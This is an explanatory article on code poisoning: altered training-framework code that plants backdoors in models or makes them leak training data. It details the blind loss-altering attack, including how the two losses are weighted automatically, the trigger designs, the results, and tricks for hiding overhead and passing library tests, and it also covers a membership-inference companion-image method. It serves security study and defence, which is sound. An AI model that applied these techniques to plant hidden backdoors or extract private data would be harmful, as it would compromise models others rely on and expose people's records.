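# Attacks on machine learning frameworks that alter training computations

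## What a training framework computes and who can change it

A machine learning model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to make the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Few people who train models write the software that does this. Most install a training framework, which is shared software, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow and the libraries built on it, that carries out the training calculations. Someone who alters that software can change what a model learns even if the training data are clean and the person running the training makes no mistake. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) studied this kind of attack, which they called code poisoning, in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*.

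### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. The framework runs the model on a batch, a small group of examples, to get outputs. It then computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong those outputs are. Next it computes the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes that describe how the loss changes as each weight changes. Finally, the optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes, updates the model.

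A model that multiplies its input by a single weight *w* is enough to show the whole cycle. Here *w* starts at 2, and the batch holds two examples: input 1 with correct answer 3, and input 2 with correct answer 6. The ideal weight is therefore 3. The model outputs 2 and 4, which are too low by 1 and 2. The loss, taken here as the average of the squared errors, is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. For each example the slope is 2 × input × (output − answer), so the slopes are −2 and −8, and the gradient is their average, −5. Because the gradient is negative, a larger *w* would lower the loss. The simplest optimiser subtracts the gradient times a small constant, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × (−5) = 2.5, and the loss on the same batch drops to 0.625.

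Large models use the same arithmetic with billions of weights. To find all the slopes at once, the framework keeps a record, called the computational graph, of the operations that lead from inputs to loss, and works backwards through it from the loss.

Now suppose that someone has changed the loss function so that it doubles every correct answer before comparing it with the prediction. The data files and the optimiser are unchanged. The errors become −4 and −8, and from these wrong values the later stages correctly compute a loss of 40, a gradient of −20 and a new weight of 4. On the next pass the loss is 10. It has fallen by a factor of four, as in the unaltered run, and it will keep falling as *w* approaches 6.

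The first proper test on new examples would expose an alteration this crude, because the model's answers would be far too large. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to preserve the model's ordinary performance and change something that ordinary tests do not measure.

### The software behind each part

Several layers of software, usually from different suppliers, carry out each training step. Here, "training framework" means everything in the table below except the user's own script.

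| Layer | What it does in a training step | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| User script | Chooses the model, data, loss and settings, and starts the run | Written by whoever trains the model |
| Training library | Supplies ready-made models, loss functions and training loops | transformers, fairseq, fast.ai |
| Core framework | Records the computational graph, computes gradients, runs the optimiser | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX |
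| Compiler | Translates the graph into faster code for a particular chip | XLA, PyTorch's `torch.compile` |
| Numerical kernels | Carry out single operations, such as multiplying two matrices, on the chip | Nvidia's cuBLAS and cuDNN |
| Data loader | Reads examples, shuffles and modifies them, groups them into batches | PyTorch's `DataLoader` |
| Random number generator | Supplies the randomness for starting weights, shuffling and random changes to examples | Generators inside the core framework |

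Projects draw the borders between layers differently, which affects who can tamper with what. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at the three most popular PyTorch repositories on GitHub at the time. Two of them, fairseq and fast.ai, kept the loss calculation in separate modules. In the third, transformers, each model's code computed the loss in the same function that produced the outputs. Anyone who writes a model for a library designed like transformers also writes part of the model's training calculation.

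### What counts as code poisoning

Code poisoning means altering the code that trains a model, rather than the model's data or finished weights. It can happen at any layer in the table. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning*, a 2024 paper on training shared among many data holders, gives the example of an attacker who inserts code into TensorFlow's `train_step`, the function that runs the cycle described above. The paper also identifies public package registries such as PyPI as a way to introduce malicious code.

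In data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker inserts or changes training examples, sometimes very few. *Deep Learning Backdoors*, a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), cites an attack on face recognition that needed five poisoned samples in a training set of 600,000. But an auditor can look for poisoned samples in the dataset, and an organisation that produces its own images with secure cameras may leave an attacker no way to poison them. Code poisoning avoids both obstacles because the altered code can create bad examples in memory during training and leave the stored data unchanged.

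An attacker can also skip training and edit the finished weights. *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), which covers attacks on code-completion tools, explains that this only requires changing the files that store the weights. Developers typically do not track the history of those files as they do for source code. Li and colleagues describe a variant that overwrites weights in the memory of a running program. Restoring a clean backup of the weights undoes an edit to the file. With poisoned training code, however, clean weights may never have existed, and retraining with the same software will plant the same fault.

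Code poisoning is easily confused with ordinary malware, which can arrive by the same route. A package that steals passwords when installed does its damage without changing any gradients, and would do the same damage if it were a photo-editing package. *Model*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, covers a related case. Loading a downloaded model often runs code saved in the model file, and that code can contain traditional malware.

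Some attacks are borderline cases of code poisoning as defined here. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) concerns a tampered random number generator in the software around image-generating models. Code poisoning compromises the same kind of component, but this tampering takes effect when a finished model generates pictures. It falls outside the definition because it changes the model's output without changing what the model learned.

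### Backdoors and triggers

The best-studied use of code poisoning is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Li and colleagues define a backdoored model *G* in relation to a clean model *F*. *G*(*x*) = *F*(*x*) on ordinary inputs, and *G*(*x*) = *R* on inputs that contain the trigger, where *R* is an output the attacker chooses. In their example, a self-driving car's model reads ordinary stop signs correctly but reads a stop sign with a yellow square stuck on it as a speed limit sign.

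Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov broaden both parts of that definition. The trigger can switch the model to a second task, with results that depend on the input, instead of always producing one fixed answer. The trigger can also occur without the attacker adding it, as with a combination of words that an unsuspecting person writes or a rare colour of car. Such features have to be uncommon, because the hidden task and the advertised one require different answers wherever the trigger appears, and a model cannot be accurate at both if that happens often.

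A backdoor suits this attacker because a backdoored model can still pass ordinary accuracy tests, which contain few or no triggers. Code poisoning can also be used for other purposes, such as leaking the training data or making a model worse.

### Who can make the change

An outside contributor to a public project can read its source code and tests, and can make any change that a maintainer accepts. Companies routinely build on projects that dozens of people update, but the contributor cannot see those companies' data or training runs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov judged in 2020 that manual review was the only defence open-source machine learning frameworks had against malicious code.

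Someone who steals a maintainer's publishing credentials can bypass code review and release a package whose contents do not match the public source, including compiled parts that hardly anyone reads. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists compromised maintainer accounts, malicious updates and packages with deceptively similar names among the ways to compromise the Python packages that AI agents depend on. The publisher may also be the attacker. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes someone who releases honest software, waits for users to adopt it and then ships a malicious update. The reasoning is that people inspect a dependency most closely when they first consider it. These are all supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they obtain from someone else.

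An insider with access to a training cluster, by contrast, may be able to read the data, monitor the run and test the finished model, depending on permissions, and then adjust the alteration if it did not work. However, changing the copy of the framework installed on one cluster affects only the runs on that cluster. Organisations that train on their own machines tend to assume that their insiders are trustworthy, and Li and colleagues describe such pipelines as open only to trusted administrators. A company that rents its computing extends the same trust to the provider. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions backdoors planted through source code particularly in cases where someone outsources training to a more powerful entity.

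The last party is the author of model code, which ships with a particular model, defines its architecture, and is run by the framework. This author knows the architecture exactly and reaches everyone who trains that model further. The author cannot see a user's data, but the code handles every batch that passes through the model. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), the attack logic is entirely in this code and needs no specially prepared weights, so someone who inspected only the weights file would miss it.

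### The blind attacker

Apart from the insider, none of these people can see what happens to their code after they write it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call an attack under these conditions blind because the attacker cannot see or modify the training data, watch the training run or access the resulting model.

The attacker in this threat model knows the task, the likely model architectures and the general kind of data, for instance that the inputs will be photographs of everyday objects. The kind of data matters when choosing a trigger, since a white pixel is useless in pictures of the Arctic. He does not know the particular training examples or settings such as the learning rate. If he has altered only the loss calculation, he cannot change the weights directly, because the optimiser updates them. He has to supply a loss that will lead an unmodified optimiser to the model he wants.

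This is feasible because the altered function receives the model, the batch and the correct answers during training, all of which it needs for its legitimate job. The attacker cannot see any of these, so he writes general instructions that add the trigger to whatever input arrives and assign the new answer. He also cannot check afterwards whether the model learned the backdoor, or tune the balance between the hidden task and the real one. Any balancing has to happen automatically during the victim's run, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments showed that this is possible.

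If malicious code sent data back over the network, its author would no longer be blind, but defenders could notice the traffic. A purely blind attack makes no outside contact during training. The attacker uses the backdoor later, by presenting the trigger to a deployed model or waiting for someone else's input to contain it.

A long time can pass between the compromise and its effect. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) studies an attack on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. Without access to the victim's own codebase, the attacker places malicious code in a library component that stores those results for training. The paper dates the infection to when the victim adopts the component, so an investigator who examines only the training run would start after the compromise had already happened.

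### Why shared code matters

A poisoned dataset affects the models trained on it, whereas a changed loss function in a popular library can affect many unrelated training runs. For example, a hospital's image classifier and a retailer's text model may call the same few lines of code. One accepted change can therefore reach organisations the attacker doesn't know about, and each could audit its own data without finding the change.

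Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the automated tests in the three popular repositories checked only the shape of the loss (its dimensions), not its value, so they would not have caught the doubled answers in the one-weight example. One reason is that the exact value is hard to specify, because results on graphics processors vary with the hardware and with randomness in the system. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* repeated the criticism of the same projects in 2024. Neither paper establishes what the tests check now.

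Sharing code also limits the attacker. Code that runs in thousands of unrelated projects must handle data its author never saw, and a trigger made of pixels does nothing in a text model. Public code also has more potential readers, and if one of them finds the alteration, that person can warn everyone else. A given change would affect only the models that call the altered function, in the altered version, with data that suit the attack.

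### How the official taxonomies classify it

NIST and MITRE maintain the two reference classifications of attacks on AI, and altered training code fits awkwardly into both. NIST's current edition, published by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025, lists six capabilities that an attacker of predictive systems may have. One is "source code control", whose possible targets include the random number generator and third-party libraries. However, the report's index of attacks has no entry for code poisoning. The index's supply-chain category contains only model poisoning, which in the report mainly means control over a model's parameters but also covers suppliers who add malicious code to a model. The report leaves conventional cyberattacks, including those on the platforms where AI systems run, to other taxonomies, so it covers a backdoor planted with a maintainer's stolen password but not the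 theft itself.

MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, changes more often, and has moved to monthly releases according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary page from the training company CyberDefenders, gives the release of 27 May 2026 as current, though later ones have probably followed. ATLAS splits the attack between two entries. *AI Software* covers how the attacker gets in, and names PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and the packages they depend on as targets. *Poison AI Model* covers the effect on the model. It lists manipulated weights and poisoned data, then adds the catch-all "otherwise interfering with its training process", which includes altering the loss function. On D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, both entries still carry a notice that no artifacts have been defined for them. D3FEND uses artifacts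 to link an attack to its countermeasures.

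## How an altered loss calculation plants a backdoor

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack, released in 2020 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021, changes only the code that computes the loss. It leaves the victim's optimiser, model architecture, training settings and stored data unchanged. Their experiments are the main evidence that an attacker can plant a backdoor through training code without seeing the data or the model.

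### Two losses in place of one

Take a model that sorts photographs into categories. An honest loss function runs the model on a batch, compares the outputs with the correct labels and returns the loss. The altered function does this too, and keeps the result as the main loss. It then copies the batch in memory, adds the trigger to the copied photographs and gives them all the label the attacker wants, for example "hen". It runs the model on these copies and computes a second loss, the backdoor loss, which stays high until the model calls the altered photographs hens. Finally it returns a weighted sum of the two:

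loss = *a*₀ × main loss + *a*₁ × backdoor loss

The coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ set how much each task counts. The rest of the training step is unchanged, so the optimiser adjusts the model to lower the returned value, and the model gets better at both tasks. In the published attack, the coefficients are never negative and add up to 1, so the returned value always lies between the two losses. Once the model has learned the backdoor, both losses are small, so the value in the user's training log looks normal.

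The attacker writes two rules in advance, one for adding the trigger and one for choosing the new label. For a simple backdoor, the first rule overwrites a few pixels and the second always returns "hen". If the trigger is meant to switch the model to a second task, the label rule computes the new label from the correct one.

The hidden second task has to reuse the labels of the advertised one, because a backdoored model has only its original output layer. A model with five possible outputs can therefore express at most five hidden answers. Engineers who deliberately train one model for two tasks usually give each task its own output layer, so that one photograph can receive two answers.

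### Choosing the coefficients without seeing the data

An attacker who controls the training run can try several coefficients and keep the best, but a blind attacker who uses fixed coefficients must choose them in advance, even though the right values depend on the model and the data. If he sets them badly, the model will fail to learn either the backdoor or its main task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that even the best fixed values may be poor, because the two tasks conflict and the balance between them shifts during training.

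Suppose a model has two weights, and on some batch the gradient of the main loss is (3, 1) and the gradient of the backdoor loss is (−1, 2). The first entries have opposite signs, so any change to the first weight helps one task and hurts the other. With equal coefficients of ½, the combined gradient is (1, 1.5). A small step against this combined gradient lowers a task's loss if the dot product of the combined gradient and the task's own gradient is positive. The dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, is 4.5 for the main task and 2 for the backdoor, so both losses fall.

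If the victim's data make the main loss ten times as steep, its gradient becomes (30, 10), and equal coefficients give a combined gradient of (14.5, 6). The dot product of the combined gradient and the backdoor's gradient is −2.5, so the step makes the model worse at the backdoor, even though the same coefficients worked on the attacker's own data.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's solution is to have the code compute new coefficients while the victim's model trains. They use the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri described in 2012 for problems with several competing objectives. It computes each task's gradient separately. Then it looks for the non-negative coefficients, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

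minimise ‖*a*₀*g*₀ + *a*₁*g*₁‖², with *a*₀ + *a*₁ = 1 and *a*₀, *a*₁ ≥ 0

Here *g*₀ and *g*₁ are the gradients of the main and backdoor losses, and the double bars mean length. Suppose the gradients are (3, 1) and (−1, 2), the main task's coefficient is *a*, and the backdoor's is 1 − *a*. The combined gradient is (4*a* − 1, 2 − *a*), and its squared length is 17*a*² − 12*a* + 5. This is smallest at *a* = 6/17, which leaves 11/17 for the backdoor. The combined gradient is then (7/17, 28/17), or about (0.41, 1.65). Its dot product with each of the two original gradients is 49/17, about 2.9, so a small step lowers both losses by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.01, each falls by roughly 0.03.

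The possible combinations lie on the line segment between the two gradients. The vector from zero to the closest point on that segment is at right angles to it, so it has the same dot product with both gradients. (If the closest point is one of the two ends, one task gets the whole coefficient, and the other still improves at least as fast.) In the steeper case, with a main gradient of (30, 10), the method cuts the main task's coefficient to 3/205, about 1.5%. Both dot products are about 4.8, and the backdoor loss falls again without anyone having looked at the data.

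This guarantee covers only one small step on one batch, with an optimiser that simply subtracts the gradient. Popular optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient and carry over information from earlier steps, so they do not follow the computed direction exactly. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest combination is zero and no step can improve both tasks. Only experiments can show how well the method works in a real training run.

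A short formula gives the coefficients for two losses, but for more the attack uses an iterative procedure, the Frank-Wolfe method. An attacker may want a third loss to plant a second backdoor, or to train the model to get past backdoor scanners, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also did. In every case, the altered code computes these gradients only to choose the coefficients.

### What the experiments showed

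Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov implemented the attack in PyTorch and tested it on four tasks. In the table, "clean" means a model trained or supplied without the attack. Backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's intended answer.

| Main task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Main accuracy, clean → backdoored | Backdoor accuracy, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
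| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | 9-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects, fine-tuned | 9-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects, fine-tuned | Single pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects, fine-tuned | Toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
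| Count faces | Single pixel | Identify a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The object-recognition tests used ResNet18, a small image model, and ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In the first test, the model trained from scratch for 90 passes through the data, with settings taken from PyTorch's published examples. In the others, the attack ran while an already trained model trained for five more passes, as it might in a routine update. None of the attacks lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images by more than 0.4 points. A user who saw the score drop from 69.1% to 68.7% would have little reason to suspect the software.

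The toy is the most practical of these triggers, since an attacker can put it in front of a camera without editing a digital image. During training, the altered code drew the toy as green and yellow rectangles on each incoming photograph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then tested the model on pictures they took at a zoo with the real toy in view. The drawing was crude but evidently close enough for the model to respond to the real toy.

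The number-reading task, a simplified version of reading the amount on a cheque, used 60,000 images, each made by placing two handwritten digits side by side. The model normally reads an image of 73 as 73. One trigger makes it answer 10, the sum of the digits, and another makes it answer 21, their product. The label rule computes both results from the correct answer alone, so it applies to images the attacker has never seen. The backdoored model got 95.17% of the sums and 95.47% of the products right. This is a harder test of the method than the "hen" backdoors, because the model had to learn three tasks at once and use one set of outputs for all of them.

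Face identification is the weakest result and the most worrying use. The model's advertised task is to count the people in a photograph, for instance to measure how full a room is, and it has five outputs, from "1" to "5 or more". When one particular pixel is switched off, the same outputs stand for four chosen people and "none of them". The backdoored model recognised the four with 62% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing among five answers, though a purpose-built face recogniser would do far better. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider the figure high, given that neither the architecture nor the sampling of the photographs suited identification and that the four people appeared in only a small share of the images.

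This experiment also stretches the meaning of "blind", because the code has to identify who is in each training photograph to compute the backdoor loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that it could use the image's metadata or run its own face classifier. They picked four people with more than 90 photographs each in the dataset, but an attacker who wants to track a particular person cannot ensure that the victim's training photographs include that person.

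In the last experiment, the backdoor works without anyone tampering with the input. The researchers fine-tuned a version of the language model RoBERTa with 82 million weights on 10,000 film reviews to label each one positive or negative. The altered code replaced a random part of a review with the name of Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films, and marked the result as positive. Afterwards the model labeled 98% of reviews containing the name positive. That figure should be compared with the clean model's 53%, since there are only two labels and many reviews are positive anyway. The paper reproduces two scathing reviews by real people that mention Wood in passing, and the backdoored model labels both positive. The backdoor barely affects the ordinary accuracy score because few reviews in the test data contain the name. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that similar backdoors could target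 software that screens job applications or detects abusive comments.

### How much the computed coefficients matter

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the number-reading task to compare MGDA with fixed coefficients of 0.33 for each of the three losses.

| Method | Reading numbers | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76% | 0.99% | 9.59% |
| Fixed, 0.33 each | 94.48% | 94.03% | 93.13% |
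| MGDA | 96.04% | 95.47% | 95.17% |

(The clean model "adds" correctly almost 10% of the time because a single-digit number such as 04 equals the sum of its own digits.)

MGDA is slightly better in every column. The paper's text puts its advantage on the main task at 3% or more, but the figures in the table differ by 1.56 percentage points. An attacker with no information would try equal coefficients first, and here equal coefficients planted both backdoors with over 93% accuracy. Fixed coefficients can fail, as the example with the steep gradient shows, but they didn't fail in this comparison. MGDA also did better than feeding the model a fixed share of triggered examples in each batch, at every share tested.

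Searching source code for signs of MGDA would not be enough to protect a defender, because an attacker could instead add a second loss multiplied by a constant. This cruder change takes far fewer lines and may work nearly as well on an easy task.

### Time and memory

A normal training step has one forward pass, which runs the model on the batch, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov count one extra forward pass and two extra backward passes for each batch the basic attack alters. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, which is a common rule of thumb, an altered step takes about 2.7 times as long as a normal one. Memory use also rises because each forward pass stores its own computational graph.

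An overhead that large would be hard to miss, but the code can reduce it in three ways. It can reuse coefficients instead of computing them each time. It can also start the attack only when the model has almost finished learning its main task, since the backdoor is usually much easier to learn. In the ImageNet run from scratch, the attack began only when the loss had fallen below a set level. Finally, the code can leave most batches unaltered. In one version of the film-review attack, it altered only a tenth of the batches and replaced half the examples in each, so about 5% of all examples carried the trigger. If altered batches took 2.7 times as long, a run with one altered batch in ten would take about 17% longer, and replacing examples instead of adding copies should reduce that further.

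The light version reduced accuracy only slightly, and the choice of settings affected accuracy more than the backdoor did. Across the settings that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried, the film-review model scored between 90.7% and 91.4% without the attack and between 90.4% and 91.2% with it.

The extra time is hard to notice without a normal training time to compare it with. Training speed and memory use vary with the graphics card, the batch size and other settings, so a user who starts a new project on new hardware doesn't know how long training should take. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that resource use can reveal the attack only for models with known, stable baselines. A company that retrains the same model every night on the same machines has such a baseline, so a sudden slowdown after a software update would be a useful warning.

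Because of these savings, a defender who inspects only the first hour of training, or a few randomly chosen steps, could find nothing wrong even in a run that ends with a working backdoor. The defence that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose, which compares the computational graph with a trusted copy, therefore has to check every step.

### What the tests in popular libraries check

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added the film-review backdoor to a copy of the transformers library, which still passed all of its unit tests because they checked only the shape of the loss. Testing is also difficult, according to Li and colleagues, because the malicious loss is designed to preserve normal training behaviour.

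Testing in transformers has improved only in part. Hugging Face, which maintains the library, tells contributors in its current guide, *Writing model tests*, to run a new model once for each task it supports and check the shape of the output. Separate nightly tests load real pretrained models and compare their outputs with stored values. These nightly tests would catch a change in what a finished model computes, but they don't train the model or compare losses.

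The main addition is a test that trains a tiny model on one small batch until it has memorised the batch. The Transformers log entry *test ci training for text model only* records that the developers limited the test to text models, included a check on the size of the gradient and loosened the pass threshold "a bit". The standard test class for models that generate text includes the test, but the classes for models that combine text with images or audio do not. Encoder-only models such as RoBERTa have no standard class, and contributors choose which tests to include.

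A memorisation test can catch a loss that stops a model from learning, but it is much less likely to catch a backdoor, because a backdoored model still learns its main task. Even the crude alteration that doubles every correct answer could pass the test, because the model would memorise the doubled answers and the loss would fall towards zero as it should.

A wrong loss value can go unnoticed for a long time, as an accidental bug in Hugging Face's library shows. Many users save memory with gradient accumulation, which splits a large batch into pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the model. The result should be the same as for the whole batch, but in October 2024 a user reported that it was not. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains the cause. The correct loss is the total over all pieces divided by the total number of tokens, the words and word fragments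 that a language model processes. The library instead calculated the average loss for each piece and then averaged those results. Suppose one piece has 10 tokens and a total loss of 20, and another has 90 tokens and a total loss of 90. The correct value is 110/100 = 1.1, but the library's method gives (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The short piece therefore has too much influence on training.

The company wrote that the problem had been in transformers "for some time", and it had a fix ready in less than 24 hours. Someone found the error by comparing the losses from two runs that should have matched. Other projects still lack a routine test for this. In April 2025 a developer of verl, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, opened a request, verl's *[FR] Tests for gradient accumulation* (2025), for tests that the loss on the same examples is equal with and without gradient accumulation.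 The request was still open in mid-2026.

A loss value is easy to check when the inputs are fixed and small. R Project's *test nn loss* (2025), a test file for the torch package in the R programming language, does this for one loss function. It supplies a prediction of 0.1 where the correct answer is 0 and requires the result to equal −log(0.9), about 0.105, to within one ten-millionth. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for sorting things into categories, the file checks only that the result is a tensor, the framework's basic container for numbers.

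Wider use of such tests would offer limited protection. The blind attack needs to run the model a second time, which a function that receives only a prediction and a correct answer cannot do. The malicious code therefore has to be somewhere with access to the model, such as the function in transformers that formerly computed both the outputs and the loss. A useful test would have to run that whole function on a real model and compare the loss with an independent calculation. It would also have to do so late in training, since an attack that waits for the model to converge returns correct values until then.

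The 2024 fix also moved the loss code. Hugging Face gave its models, starting with the most popular ones, a shared property that selects a loss function from a common list. Reviewers now have fewer places to look, but a malicious change to a shared function would affect more models than a change to a single model's code. The fix doesn't show what fairseq and fast.ai test today.

### Whether the attack would work on current models

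Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's models were small even for 2020, and each experiment relied on knowing what the victim was training. The arithmetic rule, for instance, assumes that the labels are two-digit numbers. The researchers also wrote the attack code and ran the training themselves, so they could correct mistakes between runs, whereas a real blind attacker gets one attempt and no feedback.

Later work has reused parts of the method. *Detector Collapse* (2024) uses MGDA to backdoor object detectors for self-driving cars, aiming to make their performance collapse when the trigger appears. But the attack through shared code has had little follow-up. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, judged that code poisoning had the widest range of victims of any backdoor route. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still described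 poisoned datasets as the most intensively studied route in its field, and its list of ways to insert a backdoor had no category for altered training code.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the blind attack on a modern text-generating model. The Ed Wood experiment used a language model, but only to choose between two labels.

There is good evidence that text-generating models can learn backdoors from examples. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes poisoned training data that made a code-writing model produce code with a particular kind of security flaw in 90.9% of cases when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it did so in 5.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for the original model. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), poisoning 1% of the training data (454 examples) gave the attack a 99.1% success rate in a model that operates websites on a user's behalf.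 The compromised models did their ordinary tasks as well as clean ones. An altered loss function also trains the model on examples, and it could in principle supply similar ones from the computer's memory.

The harder part would be to write those examples without seeing the victim's data. In a classifier, the attacker's rule only has to swap one label for another. To teach a code-writing model to insert security flaws, the rule would have to turn any correct program in the data into a plausible flawed one. A fixed reply, such as a refusal or an advertisement, would be much easier to generate. Memory is another obstacle, because large models often fill most of the memory on the chips that train them, and storing a second computational graph could crash the run. An attack that replaces some examples in a batch instead of adding more would largely avoid that problem.

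The most similar published attack on language models is the model-code attack in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*. Like the blind attack, it works during ordinary fine-tuning without further contact with the attacker, even though the victim controls the training scripts, data preparation and framework. However, its purpose is to let the attacker recover secrets from the victim's training data by querying the finished model.

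## How altered training code makes a model leak its data

An organisation can keep its training data on its own machines and still let outsiders use the resulting model. Altered training code can leak the data through that model, even if the training machines never connect to the internet. During training, the code makes the model memorise information the attacker has chosen. Once the organisation releases the model, the attacker reads the information from the weights or recovers it by querying the model.

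Models also memorise some of their training data when the training code is unaltered. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes this unintended memorisation as a tendency to retain rare details that have nothing to do with the task. An attacker who relies on it gets whatever the model happened to retain, while one who alters the code can choose what the model retains and decide in advance how to retrieve it.

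### Photographs inside a yes-or-no classifier

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) is an early demonstration. It considers a dishonest supplier of training code whose customer runs the code on a secure platform. Like the backdoor attacker, the supplier cannot observe the training. The supplier learns about the data only from the finished model. Online marketplaces already offered similar arrangements. On Algorithmia, for example, customers could pay to run other people's training programs on their own data, with internet access blocked.

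If the customer publishes the weights, the supplier can hide a lot of data in them. Each weight in these models was a 32-bit number, which is more precision than the model needed. After training finished, the altered code overwrote the least significant bits of the weights with compressed training data. One text classifier stored 70% of its roughly 10,000 training documents this way, with almost no change in accuracy. Rounding the weights to a lower precision before publication, as many developers do to save memory, would destroy the hidden data.

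The supplier's task is harder if he can only send inputs and read the answers. Song and colleagues tested this case with a classifier that labels faces as male or female, so each answer reveals only one bit. Their code added artificial images to the training set, with labels that encoded the pixels of real training photographs, one bit per label. No pattern connects these images to their labels, so the model can only memorise the pairs. The attacker later generates the same images, submits them in order and reconstructs the photographs from the answers. Princeton CITP's *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?* explains that this attack required changing only the data preprocessing, not the training procedure.

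The attack recovered 17 faces. Each photograph had 50 × 50 = 2,500 grey pixels, which the code recorded at 4 bits each, so one face took 10,000 artificial images and 17 faces took 170,000. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 96.9%. But the artificial images made the training set four times as large as the one the customer supplied, and the attacker needed 170,000 queries to extract the faces. A customer who monitored the number of training examples or the number of queries could have noticed the attack.

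Memorisation can also make the model worse at its real task. A face recogniser that stored 44 photographs lost 3.7 points of accuracy, and smaller models stored less. These limits are severe for an attacker who wants whole images, although Song and colleagues point out that recovering even one medical image would be a serious breach.

### Finding out whose records the model learned from

An attacker who only wants to know whether a particular record was in the training set needs far less of the model's capacity. Trying to determine this is called membership inference. Membership can be sensitive because of what the records have in common. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a person's scan was in the training set also learns the diagnosis.

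Ordinary membership inference relies on models' tendency to have a lower loss on examples they trained on (members). The difference is often small, so the usual test is how many members an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) found that a strong existing method identified an average of about 13% of members when used against unaltered image classifiers, with a range of under 1% to 43% across five datasets.

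For each training image, the altered code computes a secret companion image of random noise, which depends on the original's exact contents, and trains the model on both. These extra examples add a second term to the loss, much like the backdoor loss. The noise contains no pattern to learn, so the model memorises each companion. An attacker who has someone's image can compute its companion and submit it to the trained model. If the model responds as it does to memorised examples, the original was in the training set.

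With this method the attacker identified an average of 99.99% of members, while still wrongly naming 0.1% of non-members. Suppose he holds scans of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training set. He would correctly name about 130 of the 1,000 by attacking an unaltered model, and essentially all of them by attacking the altered one. In both cases he would also wrongly name 99 non-members.

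The average loss of accuracy was 0.77 points, and the largest was 2.92. In the same tests, an earlier attack that poisons the training data instead of the code raised the identification rate only to about 32% and lowered accuracy by an average of 46.5 points.

A privacy audit would probably not reveal the problem. Auditors usually query a model with its training records or slight variations of them. On that test, the altered and unaltered models leaked about the same amount, roughly 13%, because the extra information is in the responses to companions that the auditor doesn't know about.

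The altered code has other detectable effects. Chen and Pattabiraman added extra normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network. Anyone who compares the model's architecture with the expected one can see these layers, although they also have legitimate uses. The attack needed them for its full result, as a version that altered only the loss calculation identified about 52% of members and reduced accuracy more. Training time also rose from 85 to 165 minutes, or to 108 minutes when companions replaced some of the real examples in each batch.

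The attacker must also have an exact copy of the record he is asking about, since a slightly different image produces a different companion. Chen and Pattabiraman suggest slightly modifying the records as a countermeasure. They tested only image classifiers. They report that they did not carry out such an attack outside the laboratory and that they know of no earlier study of code poisoning that did.

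### Stealing secrets from a fine-tuned language model

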